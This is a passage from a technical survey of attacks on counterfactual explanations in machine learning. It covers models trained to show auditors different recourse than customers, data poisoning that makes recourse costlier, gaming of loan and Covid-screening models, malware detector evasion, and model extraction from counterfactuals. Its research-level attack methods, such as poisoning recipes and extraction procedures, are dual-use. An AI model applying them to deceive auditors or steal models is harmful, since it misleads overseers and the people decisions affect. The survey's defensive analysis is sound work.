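| The record plus random noise | 11.7 | 10.3 | 8.59 | 1.2 times | 75.3% |

Adding noise to the search's starting point almost eliminated the effect of the hidden shift. The noise had a standard deviation of 1 on every feature, so its total size was typically more than 200 times that of the shift. In the loan example, a search with a noisy start would begin above £10,020 about half the time and find the easier route. The owner can therefore no longer direct the auditor's and customers' searches to different routes.

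The fall in accuracy to 75.3%, which Slack and colleagues describe as a drawback of this remedy, mainly harms the dishonest owner, because it was measured on a model trained to deceive. An honest lender's model stays just as accurate when an auditor starts the search from a different place. The dishonest owner would also gain little from the deception, since the changes required of the protected group are now about 14% larger than those required of the other group, and the shift barely reduces the changes required of the favoured group. The drawback for honest users is that two searches for the same person may return different advice.

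The second remedy is to let the search change fewer features. Starting with all 99, the researchers repeatedly removed ten at random and trained a new deceptive model, until 59 were left. As the number fell, the owner could no longer create recourse that required only small changes, and the models' accuracy hardly changed. However, the search can't reveal discrimination based on a feature it can't change, so an auditor who used this remedy would have to keep features such as race and sex in the search.

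The third remedy is to use a smaller model, but this could reduce accuracy for honest owners too. Cutting the model to a quarter of its parameters made the manipulation much less effective but lowered accuracy from 80% to 72%. Slack and colleagues recommend using the most compact model that is accurate enough for its purpose.

Methods that look for plausible counterfactuals may also be harder to manipulate. The reduction was 2.6-fold for prototypes and 20.1-fold for Wachter's method. The researchers suggest that the simplicity of Wachter's objective makes it easier to manipulate. But plausibility can't be the whole explanation, because the sparse variant of Wachter's method has no plausibility term and its reduction was only 2.3-fold.

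### Adding false records to the training data

An outsider who controls neither the model nor the explanations may still be able to contribute data. A credit bureau supplies payment histories, and a clinic enters patient records. Research on data poisoning has mostly focused on making models less accurate, but someone can also add records to make recourse require larger changes.

The researchers who defined this attack compare two models. Let h be the model trained on the original data, h′ the model trained after someone has added false records, and c(*x*, h) the cost of recourse for person *x* under model h. The poisoning succeeds if, summed over the people it targets,

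Σ c(*x*, h′) > Σ c(*x*, h)

An attacker can target one person, a group or everybody. Ideally for the attacker, the changes recommended to everyone else remain about as difficult on average, the model stays accurate, and the false records resemble real ones.

The false records describe people who would only just qualify, but label them as refused. The effect is simplest to see in a nearest-neighbour model, which gives each applicant the same decision as the most similar person in the training data. Suppose the data contain a refused applicant with savings of 0 and an approved one with savings of 4. The decision boundary is halfway between them, so the refused applicant needs savings of 2. If someone adds a false refusal at 2, the boundary moves to 3, halfway between the false record and the approved one, and the refused applicant needs 50% more savings than before.

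A single false record may not raise her cost of recourse much if she has other ways to qualify. Suppose the data also include an approved applicant with an income of 5 and no savings. The false record about savings doesn't stop her from getting approved by raising her income to 2.5, so her cost rises only from 2 to 2.5. The researchers therefore based their false records on several counterfactuals instead of only the nearest. They proved that their method raises the cost for a targeted person in nearest-neighbour models that use only the closest record.

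They also have a theorem for linear classifiers, where the effect is less local because a straight boundary can't bend around a few false records, so the whole line has to move. Suppose false refusals lead the small lender, in the version that ignores sex, to require 3*a* + 4*b* to be at least 12 instead of 10. The applicant at (0, 0) now needs to save 3 units instead of 2.5. The change also affects other applicants. Someone with an income of 1 and savings of 2 scores 11, so the lender would have approved her before and now refuses her.

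### How much poison it takes

The researchers tested the attack on German Credit, Communities and Crime, and the records of 442 diabetes patients, with three kinds of model and four counterfactual methods. They used DiCE to decide where to put the false records, whichever method they were attacking. An attacker therefore needs some way of generating counterfactuals for the model, but doesn't need to know which method will produce the explanations. In the experiments by Slack and colleagues, the model owner does need to know the method.

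The table gives the median increase in the cost of recourse when the attack targeted everyone. The percentages are the amounts of poisoned data at which the increase was significant.

| Model and data set | Nearest training record (10%) | DiCE (10%) | Prototypes (20%) | FACE (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, German Credit | 4.94 | 7.59 | 8.33 | −0.91 |
| Linear, diabetes | 2.28 | 2.23 | 2.46 | −0.03 |
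| Linear, Communities and Crime | 9.81 | 9.45 | 14.22 | 15.24 |
| Random forest, German Credit | 3.56 | 4.90 | 6.05 | 2.35 |
| Random forest, diabetes | 0.64 | 0.91 | 1.84 | −0.24 |
| Random forest, Communities and Crime | 4.32 | 6.85 | 13.65 | 11.17 |
| Neural network, German Credit | 1.06 | 1.93 | 0.38 | 2.36 |
| Neural network, diabetes | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.24 | 1.60 |
| Neural network, Communities and Crime | 5.18 | 6.65 | 9.04 | 11.81 |

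Recourse costs, measured in Manhattan distance, rose in 33 of the 36 combinations. The increases were largest for Communities and Crime, as expected, because Manhattan distance adds up the changes across all features and this dataset has about 100. They don't measure how much harder recourse became in percentage terms. Except with FACE, the linear model was always more affected than the neural network, perhaps because the linear model's whole boundary has to move.

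FACE and prototypes needed two to four times as much poisoned data as the other methods. The researchers suggest that searching for plausible counterfactuals makes a method more stable, which fits the weaker effect that Slack and colleagues found with prototypes. FACE was the only method whose costs ever fell, possibly because it avoids regions with few records. The false records fill in the area near the boundary, so FACE may accept counterfactuals there that it would otherwise have rejected.

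Each German Credit model had about 800 training records, so an attacker would have to add at least 80 false ones (10%), or at least 320 for FACE. That is too many for one dishonest applicant, but a company that supplies data in bulk could add them. The experiments tested no amount below 5%, so they don't rule out an effect from smaller amounts.

Targeting one group was harder. The researchers poisoned the data for only one sex or racial group and measured how much the difference in costs between groups grew. It took 10% poison for the method that returns the nearest training record, 40% for DiCE and FACE, and 50% for prototypes. The difference grew in 35 of 36 combinations, but by less than 0.1 in four of them. The researchers think the groups overlap too much for an attacker to raise one group's costs without raising the other's. Many of the models already treated the groups quite differently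 before the poisoning, so an auditor who finds a large gap can't assume an attacker caused it.

The researchers tested attacks on individuals only with a neural network and the diabetes data, because they had to construct a new set of false records for every patient with an unfavourable prediction. These attacks raised the costs by more than the attacks on groups did.

### Why the false records are hard to find

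Unlike the models that Slack and colleagues trained, the poisoned models became less accurate as the amount of poison increased, especially when the attack targeted everybody. The model's owner could notice this drop, but only by testing the model on clean data. If the test records come from the same contaminated source, some of them will have the same false labels, and predictions that match those labels will count as correct.

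The researchers also tried to find the false records with two standard outlier detectors, Isolation Forest and Local Outlier Factor. They set up both with clean data, an advantage the detectors might not have in practice. The flagged records were often false, but the detectors missed most of the false records. They found a smaller share of them than random flagging at the true rate of poisoning would find. For instance, if 10% of the records are false, flagging a random 10% of all records finds about a tenth of the false ones.

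This result makes sense because an outlier detector looks for people with unusual features, while the false records describe ordinary people near the decision boundary and are wrong only in their labels. An owner could instead look for records whose labels differ from those of similar people, but honest labels also differ near the boundary, because some borderline borrowers repay and others don't.

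Another approach is to look for the records that affect explanations most. Researchers have adapted a technique for measuring each training record's contribution to a model's accuracy to measure its influence on explanations instead. They have used it to study differences in how difficult recourse is. The calculation requires training many models on different parts of the data, but a faster version doesn't fully train each model. An owner could use the results to decide which records to check by hand, although genuine records can also be influential.

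### A poisoned detector in a water network

The researchers also demonstrated poisoning on explanations of events detected in a water distribution network. These explanations are for an operator who wants to know what caused an alarm, so the "cost of recourse" is the total change in sensor readings that would have prevented the alarm. If poisoning increases that total, the detector can still detect events correctly, but the explanation becomes less useful for identifying their cause.

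Suppose a detector is trained on past readings labelled "normal" or "event". A leak near the second of four pressure sensors produces the readings (48, 43, 47, 49). The closest readings that the detector classifies as normal are (50, 48, 49, 50), so the explanation is (+2, +5, +2, +1). Half of the total change is at the second sensor, so the operator sends a crew there.

Now suppose someone adds false records that label slightly low but normal pressures as "event". The detector no longer accepts (50, 48, 49, 50). The closest readings it accepts might be from a night when people used little water and every sensor read 55, which would make the explanation (+7, +12, +8, +6). The total change rises from 10 to 33, and only about a third of it is at the second sensor. The operator could conclude that pressure has dropped across the whole network and check the pumps first. The poisoned detector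 would also raise more false alarms on ordinary days with slightly low pressure, which might be the first sign that something is wrong with it.

A larger total doesn't always mislead the operator. If every number in the original explanation doubled, the second sensor would still stand out just as clearly. To find out whether poisoning sends crews to the wrong place, researchers would need to measure where operators look for the fault.

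The event fingerprints in *Interpretable Event Diagnosis* might be less exposed to this attack, because that system raises alarms from prediction errors and doesn't need past readings labeled "event". As long as the rule for raising alarms stays the same, adding readings to its collection of normal ones can bring the closest match nearer but can't push it farther away. To make the fingerprints larger, an attacker would have to delete or alter stored readings, or corrupt the data from which the system learns to predict.

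## Using explanations to game decisions and evade detectors

A counterfactual can do damage even when nobody has tampered with the model, its training data or the choice of explanation. This can happen whenever people can change a feature without changing what it is meant to measure.

### Improvement and gaming

Suppose a lender earns £100 on each loan that is repaid and loses £300 on each default, so it breaks even when 75% of borrowers repay. Its model predicts an applicant's chance of repayment from how much money she has left at the end of each month and whether she uses a budgeting app. The prediction starts at 60% and rises by 5 percentage points for each £100 left over and by 15 points if she uses the app. The lender approves anyone with a predicted chance of 75% or more.

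Having more money left over really does make people better able to repay. The app is merely correlated with repayment, because careful people tend to install it, but installing it doesn't make anyone careful. An applicant with £100 left over and no app has a predicted chance of 65%, so the lender refuses her. She could get approved in either of two ways:

| What she changes | Predicted chance of repayment | Actual chance | Lender's average profit |
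|---|---|---|---|
| Has £300 left over each month | 75% | 75% | £0 |
| Installs the app | 80% | 65% | −£40 |

The first change is improvement because it makes the applicant more creditworthy, while installing the app is gaming because it changes only her score. She hasn't lied, and the advice to install the app is valid and describes an ordinary customer.

Gaming can also hurt other applicants. Suppose 100 people with £100 left over already use the app, and 80% of them repay. If another 100 people install it on the lender's advice, and 65% of them repay, the repayment rate among app users with £100 left over drops to 72.5%. Once the lender retrains its model on these loans, the lender will refuse all 200, including the careful people it used to approve.

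Sokol and Flach warned in 2019 that people could use counterfactuals to game decisions. Their example was the FICO credit score, whose formula is a trade secret partly to prevent gaming. The tip from one of their decision trees to hide a modest savings account is just as easy to exploit. An applicant could follow it by leaving a box blank, without changing her finances.

Another of Sokol and Flach's decision trees, trained on credit bureau data, would have predicted "good" instead of "bad" for a person if they had had 10 or fewer satisfactory credit accounts rather than 20. Having fewer well-managed accounts seems unlikely to make someone a safer borrower. Sokol and Flach didn't measure whether anyone would act on such advice, and they left open how many explanations a person would need to game a model.

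### Choosing explanations when people respond

A lender can choose its explanations based on how it expects people to act on them. *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior* (Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2020) models this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The lender picks a decision policy and a set of at most *k* counterfactuals, and shows each refused applicant one of them. The limit protects trade secrets, since someone who saw enough counterfactuals could reconstruct the policy.

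An applicant with record *x* then decides whether to change it to the counterfactual *x′*. She does so if

π(*x′*) − c(*x*, *x′*) ≥ π(*x*)

where π is the chance of approval and c is the cost of the change, measured on the same scale. Approval at *x′* is guaranteed, so someone who has no chance with her present record will make any change that costs at most 1. The lender wants to maximise the average, over everyone's records after they have responded, of

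π(*x*) · (P(repay | *x*) − *b*)

where *b* is the repayment rate at which it breaks even.

This objective doesn't favour the advice that is easiest to follow. Suppose the applicant with £100 left over would be willing to raise that to £300 or £500. On average, the lender earns nothing if she has £300 left over and £40 if she has £500, so it tells her to aim for £500. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez argue that the greater improvement will probably leave her better off in the long term. That may be true of someone who can wait, but she could have had the loan sooner by aiming for £300.

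The lender can do even better by also changing its policy. An applicant with £400 left over and no app has an 80% chance of repaying, and approving her would bring in £20 on average. If she is willing to reach £500, the lender's best policy is to refuse her now to get her to do so. This policy turns away some applicants the lender could profitably approve.

Finding the best set of counterfactuals is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can solve every large case in a reasonable time. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove this by showing that a solution would also solve set cover, a standard hard problem about covering a collection of items with as few groups as possible. But each added counterfactual helps less as the set grows, so the lender can repeatedly add whichever one increases its profit most and still be guaranteed at least 63% of the best possible value. When the lender also chooses the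 policy, a randomised version of this method guarantees about 37%.

In simulations based on LendingClub loans from 2007 to 2018 and a bank's credit card records, both methods earned the lender more than giving no explanations, giving those easiest to act on, or giving a diverse set. On the credit card data, where people couldn't erase a history of late payments, most of those who responded didn't become more likely to repay unless the lender also changed its policy. The combined method kept its advantage even when applicants often learned of a second explanation meant for somebody else.

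On the credit card data, the most profitable explanations also favoured applicants aged 25 to 59 and left out those over 60. Setting a quota of counterfactuals for each age group spread the improvement more evenly.

All of these gains depend on the assumption that a person who changes her record becomes as likely to repay as the people who already had that record. This rules out gaming. A lender who relied on the assumption to choose between "install the app" and "have £300 left over" would recommend the app, expecting to earn £20 per loan, but would lose £40. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, who make the assumption, acknowledge that it often fails. Since the borrowers' responses were also simulated, the experiments show how much a lender could gain if every change were an improvement.

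### Recommending only improvement

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, drop that assumption and make improvement the goal. Their method looks for the action *a* with the lowest cost that satisfies

P(good outcome | the person does *a*, her present record) ≥ *q*

where *q* is a target such as 95%. The model's decision doesn't appear in this condition. Installing the app leaves the applicant's chance of repaying at 65%, so ICR would never recommend it. For a target of 80%, it would tell her to increase the money she has left over by £300.

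She also needs to know whether the lender will approve her afterwards. König and colleagues prove that if the model's average score after the action equals *q*, and the model accepts scores above *t*, then the chance of acceptance is at least

(*q* − *t*) / (1 − *t*)

Accepted people score at most 1 and refused people score at most *t*, so an average score of *q* limits how many people can be refused. With *q* = 0.95 and *t* = 0.5, the chance of acceptance is guaranteed to be at least 90%. The guarantee weakens quickly when the target *q* is close to the threshold *t*. With *q* = 0.8 and *t* = 0.75, it is only 20%, although the actual chance may be much higher.

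ICR has two versions. The individual version needs a full causal model, with equations for how each feature and the outcome depend on their causes. Its guarantee also needs a predictor that uses the person's old record and what she did. The group version estimates the effect on similar people and can use an ordinary, well-fitted predictor. It needs only the causal graph, but it assumes that no hidden factor influences two or more of the variables. König and colleagues acknowledge that such causal knowledge is rarely available.

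They compared ICR with ordinary counterfactuals and with causal recourse, which accounts for how features affect one another but is still designed only to get people accepted. Two data sets were artificial, and two were simulations inspired by the real tasks of judging programmers' skill and screening hospital visitors for Covid. The table gives results for the individual versions with a target of 95%. "Still accepted" is the share of people accepted by other models trained on the same original data.

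| Data set | Improved: counterfactuals | Improved: causal recourse | Improved: ICR | Still accepted: counterfactuals | Still accepted: causal recourse | Still accepted: ICR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, every feature a cause | 41% | 49% | 95% | 60% | 67% | 99% |
| Artificial, one feature an effect | 17% | 23% | 96% | 67% | 73% | 98% |
| Programming skill | 0% | 0% | 98% | 76% | 66% | 98% |
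| Covid screening | 0% | 0% | 95% | 100% | 99% | 95% |

The original models accepted at least 95% of the people who followed each method's recommendations. On the programming data, both ordinary methods recommended polishing a GitHub profile, while ICR recommended getting a degree or more experience. When every feature was a cause of the outcome, people couldn't game the model, but the ordinary methods still led to improvement only about half the time or less, because they targeted a predicted chance of only 50%.

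The paper overstates two of its findings. It says the improvement rate under the ordinary methods was close to zero wherever gaming worked, but on one of those three data sets the rate was 17% to 25%. It also says other models are unlikely to accept people who followed ordinary recourse, but they accepted most of them.

The results for Covid screening look reassuring because the other models were trained only on people who hadn't yet received advice. In a smaller illustration, König and colleagues retrained a model after people had acted on its advice. The original model admitted any visitor without symptoms, so the easiest change to recommend was suppressing symptoms, for example with cough drops. Among people who did this, the model's accuracy fell from about 95% to about 5%. The retrained model relied on vaccination instead, and refused every unvaccinated person who had only treated their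 symptoms.

ICR's advice takes more effort to follow. On the programming data, its average effort score was 11.23, about 100 times that of causal recourse. That ratio is weak evidence about real careers, because the researchers chose the scores and rated a year of experience as 50,000 times the effort of one more saved code change. More importantly, they gave ICR the correct causal model in every experiment. A lender that wrongly believed the app made people careful would recommend the app with a false guarantee of improvement.

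### Malware and intrusion detectors

The operators of a security system may not want to help some of the people it makes decisions about. For a malware detector, the favourable decision is "harmless", and improving the program would mean making it stop doing harm. A malware author wants that decision for a program that is still harmful, so any counterfactual that helps her get it is a means of gaming the detector.

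Kuppa and Le-Khac studied this threat in "Adversarial XAI Methods in Cybersecurity" (2021), which the research group ASEADOS describes as one of the first works on the subject. Their adversary can submit inputs to a security model and receive its prediction and a counterfactual. Two reviews, both titled *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), summarise what this adversary can do with these outputs.

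*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reports that model extraction, or building a copy of a model from its answers, was more successful with counterfactuals than with predictions alone. The counterfactual-based attack also outperformed distillation, a standard way of training one model to imitate another. An adversary with a good copy of a detector can study how to evade it without sending the detector further suspicious queries.

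Kuppa and Le-Khac also used counterfactuals for membership inference, or deciding whether a given record was in the training data. Oksuz and colleagues accept that the attack works in principle but point out that its evaluation predates the current practice of measuring how many training records an attacker can identify while wrongly flagging very few others. The result is therefore weak evidence about how confidently an attacker could identify any particular record.

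The earlier review, *SoK* (2022), describes a third use, in which Kuppa and Le-Khac used counterfactuals to find the malware features that most influenced a classifier, then designed training records that poisoned it efficiently. Here the explanations help the attacker damage the detector, whereas in the poisoning experiments on recourse she wanted to distort the explanations themselves.

These results don't show how easily someone could get working malware past a deployed detector. A counterfactual is a list of feature values, and a program altered to match it might no longer run or do what its author wants.

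Later research has mostly addressed related problems. Oksuz and colleagues searched the literature up to August 2026 and reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. Among the studies on extraction and membership inference, they label only Kuppa and Le-Khac's data as security data. Their review does not cover evasion. In *Explainable but Vulnerable*, Mia and Pritom (2025) study cybersecurity, but their attacks manipulate the explanations themselves.

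### Would secrecy prevent gaming?

People can't exploit a rule they don't know, which is the obvious objection to explaining decisions. In the lender example, keeping the rule secret is better than giving careless advice. The lender earns £2,000 from the 100 careful people who already use the app. If it tells 100 others to install the app, it loses £4,000 on them and makes a net loss of £2,000.

But secrecy also stops rejected applicants from improving. If the lender instead told those 100 people to have £500 left over each month, and half of them managed it, its profit would double to £4,000 and 50 more people would get loans. In simulations by Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, well-chosen explanations also earned lenders more than giving no explanation, but the simulations assumed that nobody games the decisions.

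Withholding explanations also hinders attackers less than honest applicants. Someone who can submit many applications can learn from the decisions alone which inputs lead to approval. Oksuz and colleagues report that some attackers construct their own explanations from a model's predictions, so these attacks still work after the owner switches explanations off. An honest applicant who applies once can't do this. Limiting the number of queries would make the attacks harder, but the honest applicant still wouldn't learn what to change.

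A lender could instead give applicants only advice that leads to improvement. To do this, it must know which features are causes, and applicants won't hear about the app even if the app determined the outcome. König and colleagues recognise that people who want to contest a decision need to know what the model used, and suggest showing them further explanations. In their example, a person's country of origin raised her predicted Covid risk. Telling her this gives her grounds to object and creates little opportunity for gaming, because she can't change where she comes from.

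With the app, the same disclosure would invite gaming. The lender could remove the app from the model, but it would then refuse the careful people with £100 left over because it could no longer distinguish them from the others. König and colleagues also note that gaming may be justified when a model does something morally questionable. If a lender can defend its use of a feature only while applicants don't know about it, a regulator should at least be able to examine that feature.

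The case for secrecy is much stronger for malware detectors. Their operators can show counterfactuals to their own analysts and withhold them from whoever submitted the file. A developer whose harmless program the detector flags needs a remedy, but a person can review the program and correct the decision without telling her how to change the detector's output.

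## Copying a model from its counterfactuals

A lender that keeps its scoring rule secret still reveals part of it with every counterfactual. If the invented lender refuses an applicant at (0, 0) without giving a counterfactual, an observer learns only that this point is on the refused side of the decision boundary. Even if she knew that savings of 10 and no income would be enough for approval, she would need ten applications to find the savings threshold to within 0.01 by repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range. The Manhattan counterfactual, (0, 2.5), gives her the threshold at once.

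If that counterfactual is the nearest one, it also reveals the decision for many other people. No approved point is closer to (0, 0) than 2.5, so the lender refuses everyone within that distance, whatever model it uses.

An observer who knows that the model is linear can work out the whole boundary from the Euclidean counterfactual, (1.2, 1.6). The shortest path from a point to a straight line meets the line at a right angle. Here the path runs in the direction (1.2, 1.6), the same direction as (3, 4), so the boundary must have the form 3*a* + 4*b* = *c*. The counterfactual lies on the boundary, so *c* is 3 × 1.2 + 4 × 1.6, or 10.

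The Manhattan counterfactual gives only one point on the boundary and a range for its slope. Because the nearest counterfactual changes savings and leaves income alone, a unit of savings must count at least as much as a unit of income. The boundary is therefore *wa* + *b* = 2.5 for some *w* between −1 and 1. A second counterfactual can determine *w*. An applicant at (3, 0) would receive the counterfactual (3, 0.25), and the only line through both points has *w* = 0.75, the true value.

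Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, proved the general version. With a smooth distance such as the Euclidean one, one counterfactual is enough to recover any linear boundary. With Manhattan distance and *p* features, their method normally needs *p* + 1, so a model with 20 features would require 21 counterfactuals. The results also cover logistic regression. They matter for lending because, as Otto and colleagues note, banking rules often restrict non-linear models.

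The proofs assume that each counterfactual is exactly the nearest one and that features can take any value. Features that must be whole numbers or yes-or-no answers violate the second assumption. A small error in the counterfactual violates the first, but may matter less. The earlier search with λ = 10 stopped just short of the lender's boundary, at a score of −0.01. An observer who assumed that point was on the boundary would copy the rule as 3*a* + 4*b* = 9.99, which would misclassify very few applicants.

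Lenders could instead give robust counterfactuals, which remain valid after any change up to a chosen size. With a margin of 0.5, the applicant at (0, 0) would receive (1.5, 2), which is 0.5 beyond the boundary. An observer who knows the margin can subtract it and recover the boundary point (1.2, 1.6). Otto and colleagues calculate that this takes twice as many queries, because the observer also needs the decision for each starting record. But a refused applicant already knows that decision, so robust counterfactuals add little protection.

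An observer may also be limited to decisions that other people have shared. Otto and colleagues describe which further decisions any such set implies. For example, if the lender refuses someone at (0, 0) and approves someone at (2, 2), it must also approve someone at (4, 4), because the line through these points can cross a straight boundary only once.

### Training an approximate copy

Most attacks on more complex models train a second model, called a surrogate, on the original model's answers. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, were the first to do this with counterfactuals. They attacked small neural networks trained on Adult, COMPAS and a Taiwanese data set about credit card defaults. For each record the attacker submits, the service returns a prediction and a counterfactual from DiCE, and the attacker trains the surrogate on both.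 Aïvodji and colleagues measured success by surrogate fidelity, the share of test records for which the surrogate and the original give the same prediction.

On the Adult dataset, an attacker with 1,000 queries and a supply of realistic records reached a fidelity of 94% to 95%. An attacker who knew only the feature marginals (how common each value of each feature is on its own) reached about 93%. One who knew nothing about the data and submitted random records reached 84% to 86%. Knowing the target network's architecture made little difference.

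Aïvodji and colleagues point out that even the attacker with random records did better than a traditional attack, which reached 81% using 8,059 realistic records and no counterfactuals. This comparison is weak because the traditional surrogate was 76% accurate, and about 76% of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, so it may have given everyone the more common answer. If so, a surrogate that has learned nothing scores 81% on this test. The 93% result is still impressive, but results of 84% to 86% are only slightly better than 81%.

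Treating counterfactuals as ordinary training examples also puts the surrogate's boundary in the wrong place. Suppose an attacker trains a surrogate on just two points, the refused applicant at (0, 0) and her approved counterfactual at (1.2, 1.6). The surrogate's boundary tends to fall halfway between them, at 3*a* + 4*b* = 5, because the training labels don't show that the counterfactual is right at the lender's boundary and the applicant is far from it. The surrogate would therefore approve many people whom the lender refuses.

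*DualCF* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022) corrects this shift by requesting a counterfactual for the counterfactual. Suppose the lender's software places each counterfactual one point of score past the boundary as a safety margin. The applicant's counterfactual is then (1.32, 1.76), and submitting that point returns (1.08, 1.44), just on the refused side. Their midpoint, (1.2, 1.6), is exactly on the boundary.

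On two artificial and three real data sets, surrogates trained on these pairs agreed with the target more often than those from earlier attacks when there were few queries. They also varied less from run to run. But the attack requires the service to tell approved people how they could be refused, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is uncommon.

### Using only the explanations that refused people get

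*Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (Dissanayake and Dutta, 2024) shows that an attacker can copy a model without explanations for approved people. As in the lender example, the shortest path to a smooth curved boundary meets it at a right angle, so each Euclidean counterfactual gives the attacker a flat surface that touches the boundary at that point. If the approved region has no dents, these surfaces enclose it in a many-sided shape called a polytope, which fits more tightly as the attacker adds queries.

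For *n* random queries and *d* features, they show that the expected share of inputs on which the copy is wrong shrinks at a rate of

*n*^(−2/(*d* − 1))

Halving the error takes twice as many queries with three features, 32 times as many with 11, and 1,024 times as many with 21. In tests on artificial data, the error fell faster than this.

Many neural networks have boundaries made of flat pieces, and the approved region may have dents. For these, Dissanayake and Dutta divide the input space into small cells and assume that the boundary is flat within each one. A single counterfactual in each cell that the boundary crosses is then enough. If it crosses *k* cells, and a random query has at least a probability *v* of producing a counterfactual in any given one of them, the chance of a successful copy is at least

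1 − *k*(1 − *v*)ⁿ

For *k* = 10 and *v* = 1%, the formula gives at least an 82% chance of success after 400 queries and over 99.9% after 1,000. A more convoluted boundary crosses more cells and makes some of them harder to hit. Nobody outside the company would know *k* or *v*, so an attacker can't use the formula to decide when to stop, though it does show what makes a model hard to copy.

Their practical attack trains a surrogate with a different loss, which treats a counterfactual as a point that should score about 0.5, the approval threshold, and adds a penalty only if the surrogate scores it lower. Counterfactuals that already score at least 0.5 therefore don't push the surrogate's boundary back towards the refused applicants. The table compares this loss with the ordinary training that Aïvodji and colleagues used. Both are shown after 400 queries, with counterfactuals only for refused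 applicants.

| Data set | Ordinary training, real records | New loss, real records | Ordinary training, random inputs | New loss, random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 91% | 94% | 84% | 91% |
| COMPAS | 92% | 96% | 94% | 96% |
| Credit card default | 89% | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Home equity loans (HELOC) | 91% | 96% | 92% | 94% |

Dissanayake and Dutta also found that models whose scores change gradually are easier to copy. Training that makes a model more stable may therefore make it easier to steal.

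The choice of counterfactual method mattered less than one might expect from the theory for linear models. After 200 queries on the home equity data, the copy's fidelity on real records was 96% with either Euclidean or Manhattan distance. It was also 96% when applicants were shown the nearest approved record from the data, and 95% with a method for robust counterfactuals. The exception was C-CHVAE, which searches inside a generative model and gave a fidelity of only 82%. Distance from the boundary can't fully explain this, because most of the other methods also often returned points well inside the approved region. The result is promising for generative methods, but it comes from one data set.

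### Exact copies of decision trees

A decision tree tests one feature at a time, so its boundaries divide the input space into boxes. In *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) use this structure to recover a tree's decisions for every possible input.

Suppose income and savings both run from 0 to 10, and a tree approves people whose income is above 7 and whose savings are above 4. The attacker starts in the middle, at (5, 5), which the tree refuses. The nearest counterfactual changes only income, to just above 7, so the tree must split there. The attacker then examines each side separately. No counterfactual exists in the box below 7, so the tree refuses everyone there. The tree approves the middle of the box above 7, and the nearest refusal changes only savings, which reveals the split at 4. Neither of the two remaining boxes contains a counterfactual, so the copy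 is complete after five queries.

The number of queries can grow very quickly with the number of features. In the worst case, a tree with three thresholds on each feature takes 31 queries if it has two features and about 2.1 million if it has ten. Khouna and colleagues prove that no other method that keeps dividing the space in this way can do better in the worst case.

Real trees were much easier to copy. On census, credit and other tabular data, the attack needed far fewer queries than PathFinding, an earlier exact attack that requires the service to reveal which branch each input ends up in. It also made exact copies of random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, though the researchers tested forests only on COMPAS, with five features. In those tests, the number of queries grew more slowly than the size of the forest, probably because many of its trees were partly redundant.

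These exact copies require an unusually helpful service that always finds the nearest counterfactual, limits its search to a box chosen by the user, and reports when the box contains none. A refusal letter does none of this. An online tool that lets applicants set limits on the changes they would accept might come close, particularly if it used an exact solver.

### Why diversity helps applicants and copiers

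The applicant at (0, 0) is better off knowing that she could either save 2.5 units more or raise her income by 3.33. But each option would take her to a point on the boundary, and two points are enough to determine the whole line. With more features, single-feature options reveal the features' relative weights, because a feature with twice the weight needs half the change. A lender using a linear model with 20 features would disclose its entire boundary in a single letter if it gave an applicant one such option for each feature.

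Diverse counterfactuals help train a surrogate by covering more of the decision boundary. Aïvodji and colleagues found that surrogate fidelity on the Adult dataset increased when each query returned three, five or seven counterfactuals. Some of that gain may come from having more training examples, whether or not they are diverse.

Khouna et al. made a comparison that doesn't depend on returning more counterfactuals. They ran the attacks of Aïvodji et al. and Wang et al. on trees and forests, generating the counterfactuals with either DiCE or an exact solver. The surrogates were more faithful with DiCE, even though its counterfactuals weren't the nearest ones. Khouna et al. attribute this to the greater variety of DiCE's counterfactuals, which didn't all lie right next to a boundary.

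The exact attacks, by contrast, rely on each answer being the nearest counterfactual. A lender therefore can't make its explanations safe just by making them less precise. This would stop someone from calculating the boundary directly, but it could help someone train a surrogate.

### How much the explanation adds

An attacker can also copy a model from predictions alone, so a high fidelity doesn't tell a lender how much its counterfactuals contribute. The review *SoK* by Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday calls that contribution marginal leakage and defines it as

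M(A | *o*, *e*, K, Q) − M(A | *o*, K, Q)

M measures the success of an attacker A, for example by fidelity. She sees the model's predictions *o* and, in the first term, also its explanations *e*. K is what she knew beforehand, and Q is the number of queries she can make. If she reaches 93% fidelity with counterfactuals and 88% without them, all else being equal, the marginal leakage is 5 percentage points. Another way to measure it is by how many fewer queries she needs to reach a given fidelity when she has counterfactuals.

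Few studies cleanly measure how much counterfactuals leak about a model. Aïvodji and colleagues gave their two attacks different numbers of queries. Dissanayake and Dutta's table compares two ways of using the same counterfactuals, so it measures the quality of the attack rather than the leakage. Khouna and colleagues compared their method with an attack that used a different kind of extra information.

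Wang and colleagues come closer to a fair comparison. They used the same surrogate architecture and training settings with and without counterfactuals, and found that counterfactuals increased the surrogate's agreement with the original model. However, DualCF makes two requests for each starting record, so the comparison has to count both. The advantage also shrank as the number of queries grew, because enough predictions can train a good surrogate on their own. This suggests that counterfactuals add the most risk when a service otherwise reveals little, and may add little when users can already submit unlimited records and see the decisions.

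According to *SoK*, Ezzeddine and colleagues also compared extraction with and without counterfactuals. They found that ordinary counterfactuals helped, while those from a privacy-protecting generator helped much less. Kuppa and Le-Khac's security study also included an attack that used only predictions. The review's example of a clean comparison, by Yan and colleagues, concerns image classifiers and explanations that score feature importance. The explanations improved the copy's accuracy by up to 9.25 percentage points on one set of images but only 1.25 on a set of handwritten digits. The extra leakage from explanations therefore depends on the task, and a lender can't apply a figure from one data set to its own model.

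### What someone can do with a copy

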